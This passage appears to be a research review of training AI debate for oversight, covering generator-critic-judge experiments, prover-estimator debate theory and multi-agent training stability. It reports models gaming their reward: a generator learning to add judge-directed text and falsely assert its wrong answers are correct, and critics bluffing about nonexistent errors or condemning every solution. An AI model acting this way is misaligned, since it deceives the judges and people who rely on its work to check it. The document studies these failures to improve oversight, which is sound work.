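The transcripts show that the lone generator learned, among other things, to make authoritative claims, take shortcuts and add text aimed at the judge instead of the problem. One of these habits appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the solution.

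In one example, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The generator's solution always put letter 9 first after lunch. Each of the first seven letters is either already typed or still in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive later in the afternoon, so it can be missing or take any place among the remaining letters, and the correct total is 704. The generator's output repeatedly described its answer as correct, and the judge agreed.

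A critic can stop this kind of error. In another problem, the generator needed a cubic equation with three positive solutions, but it checked only that the curve's slope reached zero somewhere. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the generator's chosen value, and the judge then rejected the answer.

The critic also made weaker arguments, objecting to harmless ambiguities in the wording of problems. By late in training, it rarely accepted a solution as correct. Prompting it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded only rejections.

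#### Slower training and easily learned tricks

Part of the stability may come from slower learning. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Training a generator alone at the same slower pace would separate this effect from the critic's. Slower learning probably doesn't explain all of the stability, because debate's accuracy stopped improving and then held steady for more than half of the run.

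The critic also had to be trained, since debate did no better than the lone generator in early trials with frozen critics. Two simpler methods also failed to improve on the lone generator. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from checked answers. This is probably because tricks that exploit the judge generalise more easily than mathematical skills. A judge may have the same weakness on every problem, while each kind of problem needs its own skills. When the team trained on a fifth of the data, the lone generator's reward on the training problems rose faster.

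#### Starting from a generator told to be wrong

In another test, the generator was prompted to give a convincing wrong answer. Training overrode this instruction, and peak accuracy was close to its usual level with or without a critic. As before, debate kept the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model can drop an instruction in its prompt more easily than a habit from earlier training.

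### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps more when the judge is less capable by preventing the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They then added a third version of the game, in which the generator replies to the critique before the judge decides.

The judge stayed most reliable with the rebuttal, less so with the critique alone, and least with neither. Accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In early trials with that stronger judge, the rebuttal had not helped, probably because the critique alone already kept the judge reliable.

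The final answers improved even though the arguments got worse. With the weaker judge, the critic often bluffed about errors that did not exist, and the generator replied in more forceful language. A reply may help simply by challenging a false accusation that the judge would otherwise believe.

### Teaching a critic to tell the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. To see whether the critic lacked the ability to do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic on its own with the correct answers. They used two different rewards:

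- In the first test, the critic earned reward for correctly stating whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well.
- In the second, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict. It improved only slowly.

So the model can learn to recognise errors, but it has trouble using this ability to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick too firmly to its first impression. The second task is also harder than the critic's usual one, because the critic must defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

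The debate's rules add to the difficulty. The judge has to decide only whether the final answer is correct. Finding a flawed step doesn't settle that, since a flawed solution can still reach the right number, and the judge may then have to solve the problem itself. In the theory by Irving and colleagues, debate instead narrows the dispute until the judge needs to check only one small claim.

### When the critic defeats the judge

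Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a similar design but a less reassuring result. It used a generator, a critic and a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, with or without grounds, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment |
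|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Similar to AIME, with room to improve | Easier competition maths, nearly solved at the start |
| Order of turns | Generator, critic; with the weaker judge, also a final reply by the generator | Generator, critic; or two turns each, ending with the critic |
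| Limits | 50 to 150 words per critique, free private reasoning | 768 tokens per message, private reasoning also limited |
| Debate runs | Four | One random seed per version |
| Judge over training | Stable for a long time | Rejected more and more correct answers |

The generator was able to improve while its judge got worse because training depends on differences in reward, not on the judge's overall accuracy. A judge that accepts only 10% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but a right answer still receives 0.06 more reward on average. The generator can learn from that difference as long as it lasts.

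Several of the differences could explain why the critic won. The problems were easier, so the critic had few real errors to find. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a critic that objects only to real errors can expect to win about one game in ten, so most of its possible reward comes from attacking correct answers. The researchers had also limited the model's private reasoning to make the task harder, which reduced how much the critic could reason when checking a solution.

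The looser length limit probably contributed too, since the DeepMind critic came to dominate in much the same way before it had a word limit. The judge's weakness is another likely cause. Wrongful rejections grew more slowly when the concurrent experiment used the debaters' own model as the judge, and the critic in the DeepMind experiments also swayed the weakened judge easily.

Speaking last gave the critic a further advantage, because the generator could not answer its final accusation. Speaking order can't fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, and with a single seed, some of the difference could be chance.

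### When an untrained critic helps a judge

Other researchers have studied the judge's role without training any debaters. Their experiments show when a critique contains something a judge can use, but they can't show how a critic would change after thousands of updates that reward it for winning.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In the baseline, the generator defended its answer alone. In debate, a critic first decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for that view. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones.

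The table gives the change in that score and how often the judge checked the answer for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Change with debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic (%) | Judge checked, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
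| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. Because both conditions were missing from the same pairs, the results do not show which one matters more. The first gain also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, and was 7.3 points with a simpler one.

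All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of them didn't help their judges, so this advantage was not enough to make a critic helpful.

Where debate worked, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A generator trained alone learns to exploit its judge through this kind of error. The first critique accounted for almost all of the gain, and further replies rarely changed the verdict. This is consistent with the benefit of a rebuttal in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, because the untrained critics could agree with a correct answer, which left their judges fewer false accusations to sort out.

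#### Human judges and model judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people and models as judges on little-known scientific and technological developments (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiments with people had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

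Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. These judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their gain could come from reconsidering a poor first choice. Participants who questioned a single consultant did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Combining the judges' votes helped more than having the judges discuss the debate. A vote among people who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for a vote on their first choices. Group discussion afterwards barely changed individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

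The results for models were mixed. Without any instruction to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the others changed little.

The larger models could already answer most of the questions, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than the people's, and they had more correct answers that a persuasive false argument could overturn. The type of question may matter as well. A judge can check a line of algebra by reworking it, but it can't confirm a claim about an unfamiliar technology by reasoning alone. The maths results may therefore not extend to tasks without checkable answers, where developers would need debate most.

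#### Does the critic have to be trained?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict the effects of debate training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Choosing the best-scoring outputs then stood in for training. The critic picks the critique that lowers the judge's score the most, and the generator picks the solution that scores highest after that critique:

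chosen solution = the one with the highest value of (lowest judge score over all its critiques)

Suppose the judge scores solution A at 0.9 on its own but 0.2 after its strongest critique, and solution B at 0.7 on its own and 0.6 after its strongest critique. A generator would choose A if it faced only the judge, but B if it also faced a strong critic.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy, the pattern expected when a generator exploits the judge. Adding a critic removed this problem and also helped on proofs in the formal language Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

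A follow-up to the Arcadia experiment found that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but using the harshest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one added little in most settings.

This seems to conflict with the early DeepMind trials, in which frozen critics did not help. But the Arcadia tests covered only 28 problems, and the random variation was large enough to hide a small effect. The judge answered in one word, and the debaters could not reason privately to check an objection before making it.

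Choosing among existing answers treats each problem separately and can only find outputs the model already produces, whereas training can teach the model strategies that work on every problem, including ways to get past a fixed critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong training against any fixed source of reward to find its flaws eventually. A frozen critic would then delay exploitation without preventing it, while a critic that keeps learning can adapt to the generator's new strategies and develop its own.

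## Whether joint training settles

A model that trains alone has a fixed task, but when two agents train together, each one's improvement changes the other's task. If a critic learns to catch arithmetic slips, the generator learns to check its arithmetic, and the critic has to find something else to attack. The agents may reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither can do better by changing alone. But they may keep changing forever, or stop at an equilibrium that doesn't improve the answers.

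### A game that spirals outwards

A game with two numbers shows the problem. One player chooses x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other chooses y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone.

If y is fixed at 0.5, the first player only has to keep lowering x. If both players learn, y soon changes, and the first player may need to reverse direction. With simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the positions change as follows:

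new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0), the first step leads to (1, 0.1), which is slightly farther from the equilibrium. Every later step also increases the distance, because

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

After about 63 steps, the pair has circled the equilibrium once, and its distance from the equilibrium has grown from 1 to 1.37. Each player always moves in the right direction for the other's current position, but that position changes as they move.

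Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With steps of 0.025, one loop takes about 251 steps and adds 8% to its distance from the equilibrium. If the players take turns, so that the second sees the new x before changing y, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. Over each loop, xy then averages about zero, as it would at the equilibrium, so the game would appear to have settled if judged by the average score.

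### Telling the failures apart

Joint training can fail in at least three ways, and each leaves different signs.

| Failure | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or exploding updates | Some updates change the weights far too much | The gradient norm, which measures the size of an update, jumps |
| Cycling | Each agent keeps adapting to the other's latest strategy | New versions beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones |
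| Useless equilibrium | Neither agent can gain by changing alone, but the answers are poor | Rewards and strategies are steady while accuracy stays low |

When the critic had no word limit, it won so often that the generator had nothing left to learn from, a situation close to a useless equilibrium.

A run in which the agents have barely learned can look much like one that has reached a useless equilibrium. To tell them apart, a researcher can freeze one agent and continue to train the other. If the other agent can still increase its reward, the pair was not at an equilibrium.

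Two debaters can keep a steady win rate while both are still changing. They might improve at the same speed, or they might cycle through strategies, as two players can with rock, paper and scissors forever while each wins half the games. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which a generator and a critic from different points in training debate each other.

During a run with a 100-word limit on critiques, copies of the model were saved as checkpoints. Each generator faced the critic from the same checkpoint and the critics from 5% of training earlier and later. Later critics did better against a fixed generator for roughly the first 25% of training, and later generators won more often against a fixed critic until about 40%. After that, neither role improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. The generator therefore stopped progressing at about the same time as its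 accuracy levelled off.

This is good evidence that the run settled, at least approximately. If the strategies were cycling, as in rock, paper, scissors, each checkpoint would keep beating the one before it for as long as the cycle lasted. The comparison could still miss a cycle that finished within 5% of training, or one so slow that neighbouring checkpoints barely differed. Games against much older checkpoints would help detect a slow cycle.

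The fourfold cut in the learning rate was meant to keep training with two players stable. The game with x and y suggests why smaller steps might help, but it also suggests that they aren't enough to guarantee that training settles. Because both roles share one set of weights, learning one role can also interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory.

### A baseline for each role

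Even if strategies don't cycle, updates can be noisy because some roles receive higher average rewards than others. For example, if generators average 0.8 and critics average 0.2, a shared baseline of 0.5 is off by 0.3 for both roles.

| Turn | Reward | Advantage with shared baseline | Advantage with role's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong solution | 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Weak solution | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
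| Strong critique | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Weak critique | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The strong critique received twice the usual reward, but the shared baseline still penalises it. Over many samples this error cancels out, as with the critics' baseline in MADA-RL, but each update uses only a few samples. If the trainer penalises all of them, it shifts probability towards critiques it has not sampled, which may be worse.

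Agents that cooperate for a shared reward can have a similar problem, because some agents take part in more of the failed attempts than others. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out how this affects GRPO. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all attempts at a question, and let μₖ and σₖ be the same figures over the messages of agent k. An attempt in which the agent writes three messages therefore counts three times. The agent's average squared advantage is

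(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Suppose four of five attempts succeed, so μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.4. A search agent writes one message in one of the successful attempts, three in the failed attempt and none in the others. The rewards for its messages have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Normalising them with μ and σ gives a mean square of (0.1875 + 0.3025) / 0.16, or about 3.1, where 0.3025 is the squared difference between 0.25 and μ. Normalising them with the agent's own mean and standard deviation gives exactly 1. If the size of a message's gradient is mostly unrelated to its reward, the average squared size of the agent's gradient is also about three times as large under the first normalisation as under the second.

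Feng and colleagues tested the correction on teams that answer questions by searching for documents. One agent decides whether the team has enough evidence, another searches, and a third writes the answer. When each agent had its own Qwen2.5-7B model and was trained with ordinary GRPO, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became "not a number", meaning the calculation had failed. The team learned to avoid searching altogether.

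The table shows average accuracy over seven question-answering tests with different normalisations.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 28.0 |
| Per agent | Shared | 39.1 |
| Shared | Per agent | 42.9 |
| Per agent | Per agent | 43.8 |

Most of the 15.8-point gain comes from preventing the collapse. A single agent trained with GRPO scored 42.1%, only 1.7 points below the best team. In seven other comparisons, on maths and search, normalising per agent raised average accuracy by 1 to 4.5 points. Adding per-agent normalisation to GSPO, another training method that compares groups of attempts, raised accuracy from 34.0% to 37.1% with 3B models.

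The correction gives each agent updates of a suitable size, but it doesn't identify which message helped. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment between agents and turns can still make training unstable.

### Ranks instead of rewards

Another way to limit noise is to use only the order of the rewards. Yang and Thomason trained their policy for persisting, refining or conceding with a method called SoftRankPO. It ranks the K possible actions from 0 for the worst to K − 1 for the best, then converts each rank into a number between 0 and 1:

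p = ((rank + ½) / K)^τ

The setting τ adjusts the contrast between high and low ranks. For each p, the method then finds the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it, and rescales these points to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With three actions and τ = 1, the advantages are always −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

Ranking the rewards removes the effect of outliers. For rewards of 0, 1 and 100, GRPO gives advantages of −0.72, −0.70 and +1.41, so it hardly distinguishes the two lower rewards. Ranking separates them clearly, but it treats a trivial difference in reward the same as a large one.

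Across six tests, the policy averaged 52.1% after imitation learning alone. Further training with PPO lowered the average to 50.9%, while GRPO raised it to 54.4% and SoftRankPO to 55.4%, so ranking added one point over GRPO.

Yang and Thomason also rescaled the rewards by factors of 0.1, 1 and 10. With GRPO, accuracy rose and then fell, while with SoftRankPO it stayed steady. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number can't explain this, because GRPO divides that number out. They call the scaling "exponential", and a nonlinear change could have stretched some gaps between rewards more than others.

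The benefit of ranking is less clear for the paper's reward, which is always a whole number from −2 to 2, so extreme outliers can't occur and ties are probably common. If all three actions earn the same reward, SoftRankPO would create a false preference among them unless tied actions share a rank. The proof that its advantages are well behaved assumes no ties. Another theorem bounds the variance of the updates, but with three actions, the bound allows 1.5 times GRPO's variance.

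### Comparing links within a group

Noise also affects controllers that choose the links between agents. If a team answers an easy question correctly, ordinary policy-gradient training strengthens every link it used, including useless ones. *Graph-GRPO* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries 16 patterns of links on each question. It scores each link by the share of patterns containing it that led to a correct answer, then normalises these scores across all the links.

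Suppose the controller tries four patterns and two succeed. Link A appears in both successes and one failure, so it scores 0.67. Link B appears in one success and one failure, so it scores 0.5. Link C appears only in the two failures, so it scores 0. The average score is 0.39, so training makes A and B more likely and C less likely. If all four patterns succeed, every link scores 1 and training leaves their probabilities unchanged.

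This method compares each link with the other links rather than with leaving it out, so if every link helps but C helps least, training still makes C less likely. The scores can also be noisy because a rare link may appear in only one or two of the 16 patterns.

With GPT-3.5 agents, scoring each link separately gave an average accuracy of 92.5% on three tests, compared with 90.7% when every link in a pattern received the same advantage. Cang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to more stable training, but they compare final accuracy and show no training curves. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence that separate scoring improves credit assignment than that it makes training more stable.

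Neither Graph-GRPO nor SoftRankPO tests how agents perform when the others are also learning. Graph-GRPO trains one controller while the agents stay frozen. SoftRankPO learns from stored debates, in which the other agents' behaviour is fixed.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

Reducing noise may help agents reach an equilibrium, but the rules of the debate determine whether that equilibrium is useful. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents rules that, under certain assumptions, lead to correct answers at equilibrium.

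The protocol addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness in debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each contains no factor. A quick test can show both debaters that the number is not prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. The honest debater then knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which one to challenge.

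In the new protocol, the generator is called the prover, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to give probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
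5. They split that subclaim in the same way, until a person can judge the last one directly.

The last bet pays the prover

direction × (truth − probability)

The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the truth is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If the estimator gives a subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the prover bets that this is too high, the prover gains 0.9 if the subclaim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If such subclaims are true 90% of the time, the bet earns nothing on average. Earlier bets use the estimator's next set of probabilities in place of the truth.

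The estimator can win without finding the error. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but states that they can't all be true. It can then reject the main claim, and the prover can't expect to win a bet on any subclaim.

#### The assumptions

The guarantee for honest provers holds only if the prover can answer every subclaim it might have to defend and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For example, an argument that fails if any one of ten subclaims is false has ρ = 10. If the conclusion depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, then ρ = 4.

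A correct answer can lose the debate if every available argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their rules can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. In a July 2026 revision, they corrected an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability.

If the assumptions hold and the debate has d levels, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against any prover, some estimator can limit the average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the prover's accuracy, plus a small error. This estimator needs more computation than the prover. One factor in the amount of computation it needs is 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each step has to use few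 subclaims.

#### Who moves first

The guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the prover commits first. This order can remove the spiral in the game with x and y. If y must lie between −1 and 1 and the second player responds perfectly to x, the product equals the absolute value of x, so the first player has the fixed task of bringing x to 0.

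Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover is right with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, but the approximation must be very close. With ρ = 4 and three levels, guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires ε = 0.02. Both players must then come within 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, of their best possible rewards. The stability condition and the condition that the subclaims can be answered may each fail on at most one question in 12,800.

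The theorem describes what happens at an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training methods that converge to one but do not prove that reinforcement learning on language models will converge.

### An attempt to train the prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train this kind of debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator started as separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaims in place of a person, by majority vote over several checks.

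Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was updated in every iteration to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judges' labels. The prover was updated only in every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This follows the order in the theory, because the estimator can adjust before the prover changes again.

Neither agent learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, with no clear upward trend, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its output probabilities had moved, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

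Larger models did not solve the problem. With 3B and 8B versions of Llama, the prover's reward stayed near zero and the estimator's errors still varied widely. In a sample debate with the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

Guan and Hou call these failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They argue that the rewards in the theory do not lead gradient training to the intended equilibrium. But the limitations they list include small models, limited computation, shallow debates and weak supervision of how the prover splits claims. They also describe the judges' feedback as noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

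The prover also received few updates. It was updated once every five iterations, which gives at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations, which allowed only 24 updates. Small size alone doesn't stop a model from adapting, since Wang's 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool several judges within 150 steps. Few updates and noisy rewards are plausible reasons why the prover barely changed.

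The flat KL divergence suggests that the prover stayed close to where it started, which also conflicts with the claim that the agents converged on degenerate strategies. To show a structural mismatch, the experiment would need agents that clearly learn to increase their rewards but still settle on bad answers. The theorem's conditions did not hold either, because the estimator was inaccurate and the subclaims were often irrelevant. The experiment shows that this setup failed to learn, but it doesn't contradict the theorem or test where longer training would lead.

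Guan and Hou suggest a better order for future experiments. Researchers would first use subclaims that a program can check, then train the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, and only then train both agents together. If learning still failed, noisy labels and a poor estimator would be less likely explanations.

A structural obstacle is still possible, because the guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256, or about 0.004, while the last bet can gain or lose almost 1. For a subclaim with a probability of 0.9, that bet has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it would take about 5,900 debates to bring the standard error of the average reward down to the size of the guaranteed reward. Each extra level divides the guaranteed reward by four, so reducing the standard error to match would take 16 times as many debates. A larger model would not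 change this calculation, although an argument with a lower ρ would.

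## Whether trained debate holds up with new partners and wrong majorities

Stable training shows only that each agent has adapted to the partners it trained with. Kenton and colleagues tested for stable strategies by pairing generators and critics from a single run, so every partner shared the same training history. In use, a trained agent may face a different model, a weaker one, or a group that has already agreed on a wrong answer.

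Agents that train together can learn habits that work only within their own group. Suppose agent A solves 90% of problems and agent B solves 60%. If training rewards B for correct final answers, B may learn to copy A without checking, which raises its score to 90%. If B then copies a new partner that is right half the time, it scores 50%, ten points less than it would alone.

### Training with a partner that may mislead

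Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, trace such failures to free-riding, in which an agent leaves the effort to its partner, and to reliance on conventions that a particular pair happened to develop. They propose strategic risk aversion, which trains each agent for partners somewhat worse than its current one.

In one example game, two agents each get a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. If its partner always works, an agent gets 1 for resting and 0.6 for working, so it can learn to rest. If two agents that learned to rest in different training runs were then paired, both would get 0.

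A risk-averse agent values a strategy by imagining the partner that would hurt it most, with a penalty for imagining one too unlike the real partner:

value = minimum over imagined partners of [average reward + (1/τ) × KL divergence from the real partner]

A larger τ makes the penalty smaller and the agent more cautious. Suppose the real partner works 95% of the time. Resting yields an average reward of 0.95, but the agent values it at 0.92 with τ = 1 and at 0.30 with τ = 10. Working yields 0.6 whatever the partner does, so the agent with τ = 10 prefers to work. Qu and colleagues proved that, in symmetric two-player games of this kind, a large enough τ removes every equilibrium in which one agent bears much more of the burden than the other.

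Searching through all possible partners would take too much computation, so their algorithm trains a second policy, the adversary, to play the bad partner:

1. The agent works on the task with its adversary instead of its real partner.
2. The trainer updates the agent with PPO to raise its reward.
3. The trainer updates the adversary to lower that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the real partner's current policy.

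The penalty keeps the adversary plausible. Without it, the agent might learn to distrust everyone. The method takes about twice as long as the baseline, which trains each agent with its real partner using ordinary PPO.

When Qu and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a small cooking game, all 30 ordinary training runs ended with one agent avoiding movement while the other did the work. When agents were trained to be risk-averse, both contributed, and their scores held up with partners from other runs. Qu and colleagues also trained an agent with a pool of 30 frozen partners. This did worse than risk aversion because the partners had learned similar habits and the new agent learned to free-ride on them.

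### Debates with unfamiliar partners

Qu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models to debate grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Each cooperative debate had two agents and three rounds, including the opening answers. In the cross-play test, agents based on different models debated each other without further training.

The table gives the percentage of problems on which both agents finished with the right answer.

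| Pair | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B | 60.3 | 62.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B | 64.9 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-4B | 84.5 | 87.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-3B | 57.2 | 61.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B | 71.0 | 84.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 73.2 | 2.7 |

The average gain is 4.8 points, or 3.0 excluding the largest gain. When only one agent was right after the first round, the risk-averse pairs more often ended with both agents right and less often with both wrong. Their accuracy during training was slightly lower, which is expected because they practised with a misleading partner.

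An agent can also raise joint accuracy by deferring to a stronger partner. When paired with the 4B model, the 0.5B model did better than the 3B model, probably because it adopted more of the 4B model's answers. Testing agents with a weak partner is therefore a useful check. When the partner was an untrained Llama 3.2 1B, risk-averse training raised the 0.6B Qwen model's own accuracy from 58.8% to 67.3% and the 3B model's from 55.2% to 63.4%. The 0.5B model gained 2.6 points and the 4B model gained 1.7.

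All ten comparisons favour risk-averse training, but they reuse the same eight trained models. Each model was trained once with each method, and the published error margins cover only repeated evaluations of the finished models. Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain some of the gains, including the 13.8-point one.

The theory offers limited extra support, because Qu and colleagues proved that their method converges only for simple two-player games, and the proof requires a bonus for varied behaviour that they set to zero in the debates. They also kept the number of agents and rounds fixed in the debates. In a separate test with simulated warehouse robots, risk-averse robots trained in groups of four coped better than ordinary ones when placed in groups of ten.

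### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

A familiar group can also fail when most of its members are right at the start. In debate collapse, discussion turns a correct majority into a wrong one. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, sort debates into four outcomes according to whether the majority was right before and after the exchange. Suppose a group debates 100 questions with these results:

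| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 64 preserved | 6 lost | 70 |
| Wrong before debate | 8 corrected | 22 left wrong | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, but the majority answer changed from wrong to right on eight questions and from right to wrong on six. Another system could make the same gain by correcting two answers and leaving every right answer unchanged.

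When training improves the first answers, the rates at which debate overturns correct and wrong majorities matter more than the counts. This group loses 6 of 70 correct majorities (8.6%) and corrects 8 of 30 wrong ones (26.7%). At 90% initial accuracy and the same rates, it would lose about 7.7 correct majorities per 100 questions and correct about 2.7 wrong ones, so debate would lower its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A trained group must become better at keeping correct answers as its first answers improve.

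Li and colleagues examined 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each with three rounds among three copies of one model that had not been trained to debate. They counted 253 cases in which the agents lost a correct majority. How often agents changed their answers was a poor guide to this risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities, compared with 2.2% for Sonnet.

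### Predicting losses and preventing them

Li and colleagues asked each model to reconsider its answers after reading counterarguments at four levels of strength, to identify before any debate which models were at risk of losing correct majorities. In half of these tests, the prompt added that two other agents agreed with the counterargument. Across seven model families, those that changed their answers more often also lost more correct majorities, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Initial accuracy predicted the losses almost as well, with a correlation of −0.82, and requires no extra testing.

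Disagreement among the first answers better predicted which individual debates would lose their majority. In a smaller set of debates, one that lost its majority had an 88% chance of having more initial disagreement than one that kept it, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for the counterargument tests was 71%. Of the 253 losses, 149 began in the first exchange.

Acting on these warnings is harder, because disagreement also comes before corrections. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 debates and kept the initial majority answer each time. This saved 251 correct answers that the debates had lost but gave up 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Keeping the initial majority would be worthwhile only if losing a correct answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as missing a correction. They also trained a program on the results of the counterargument tests to decide when to keep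 the initial majority, and it learned never to do so.

A narrower rule kept the initial majority answer only if the majority changed in the first exchange. On 1,255 other debates, this prevented 74 losses and gave up 56 corrections. All the prevented losses came from four models that were especially prone to collapse. For the other models, the rule only gave up seven corrections.

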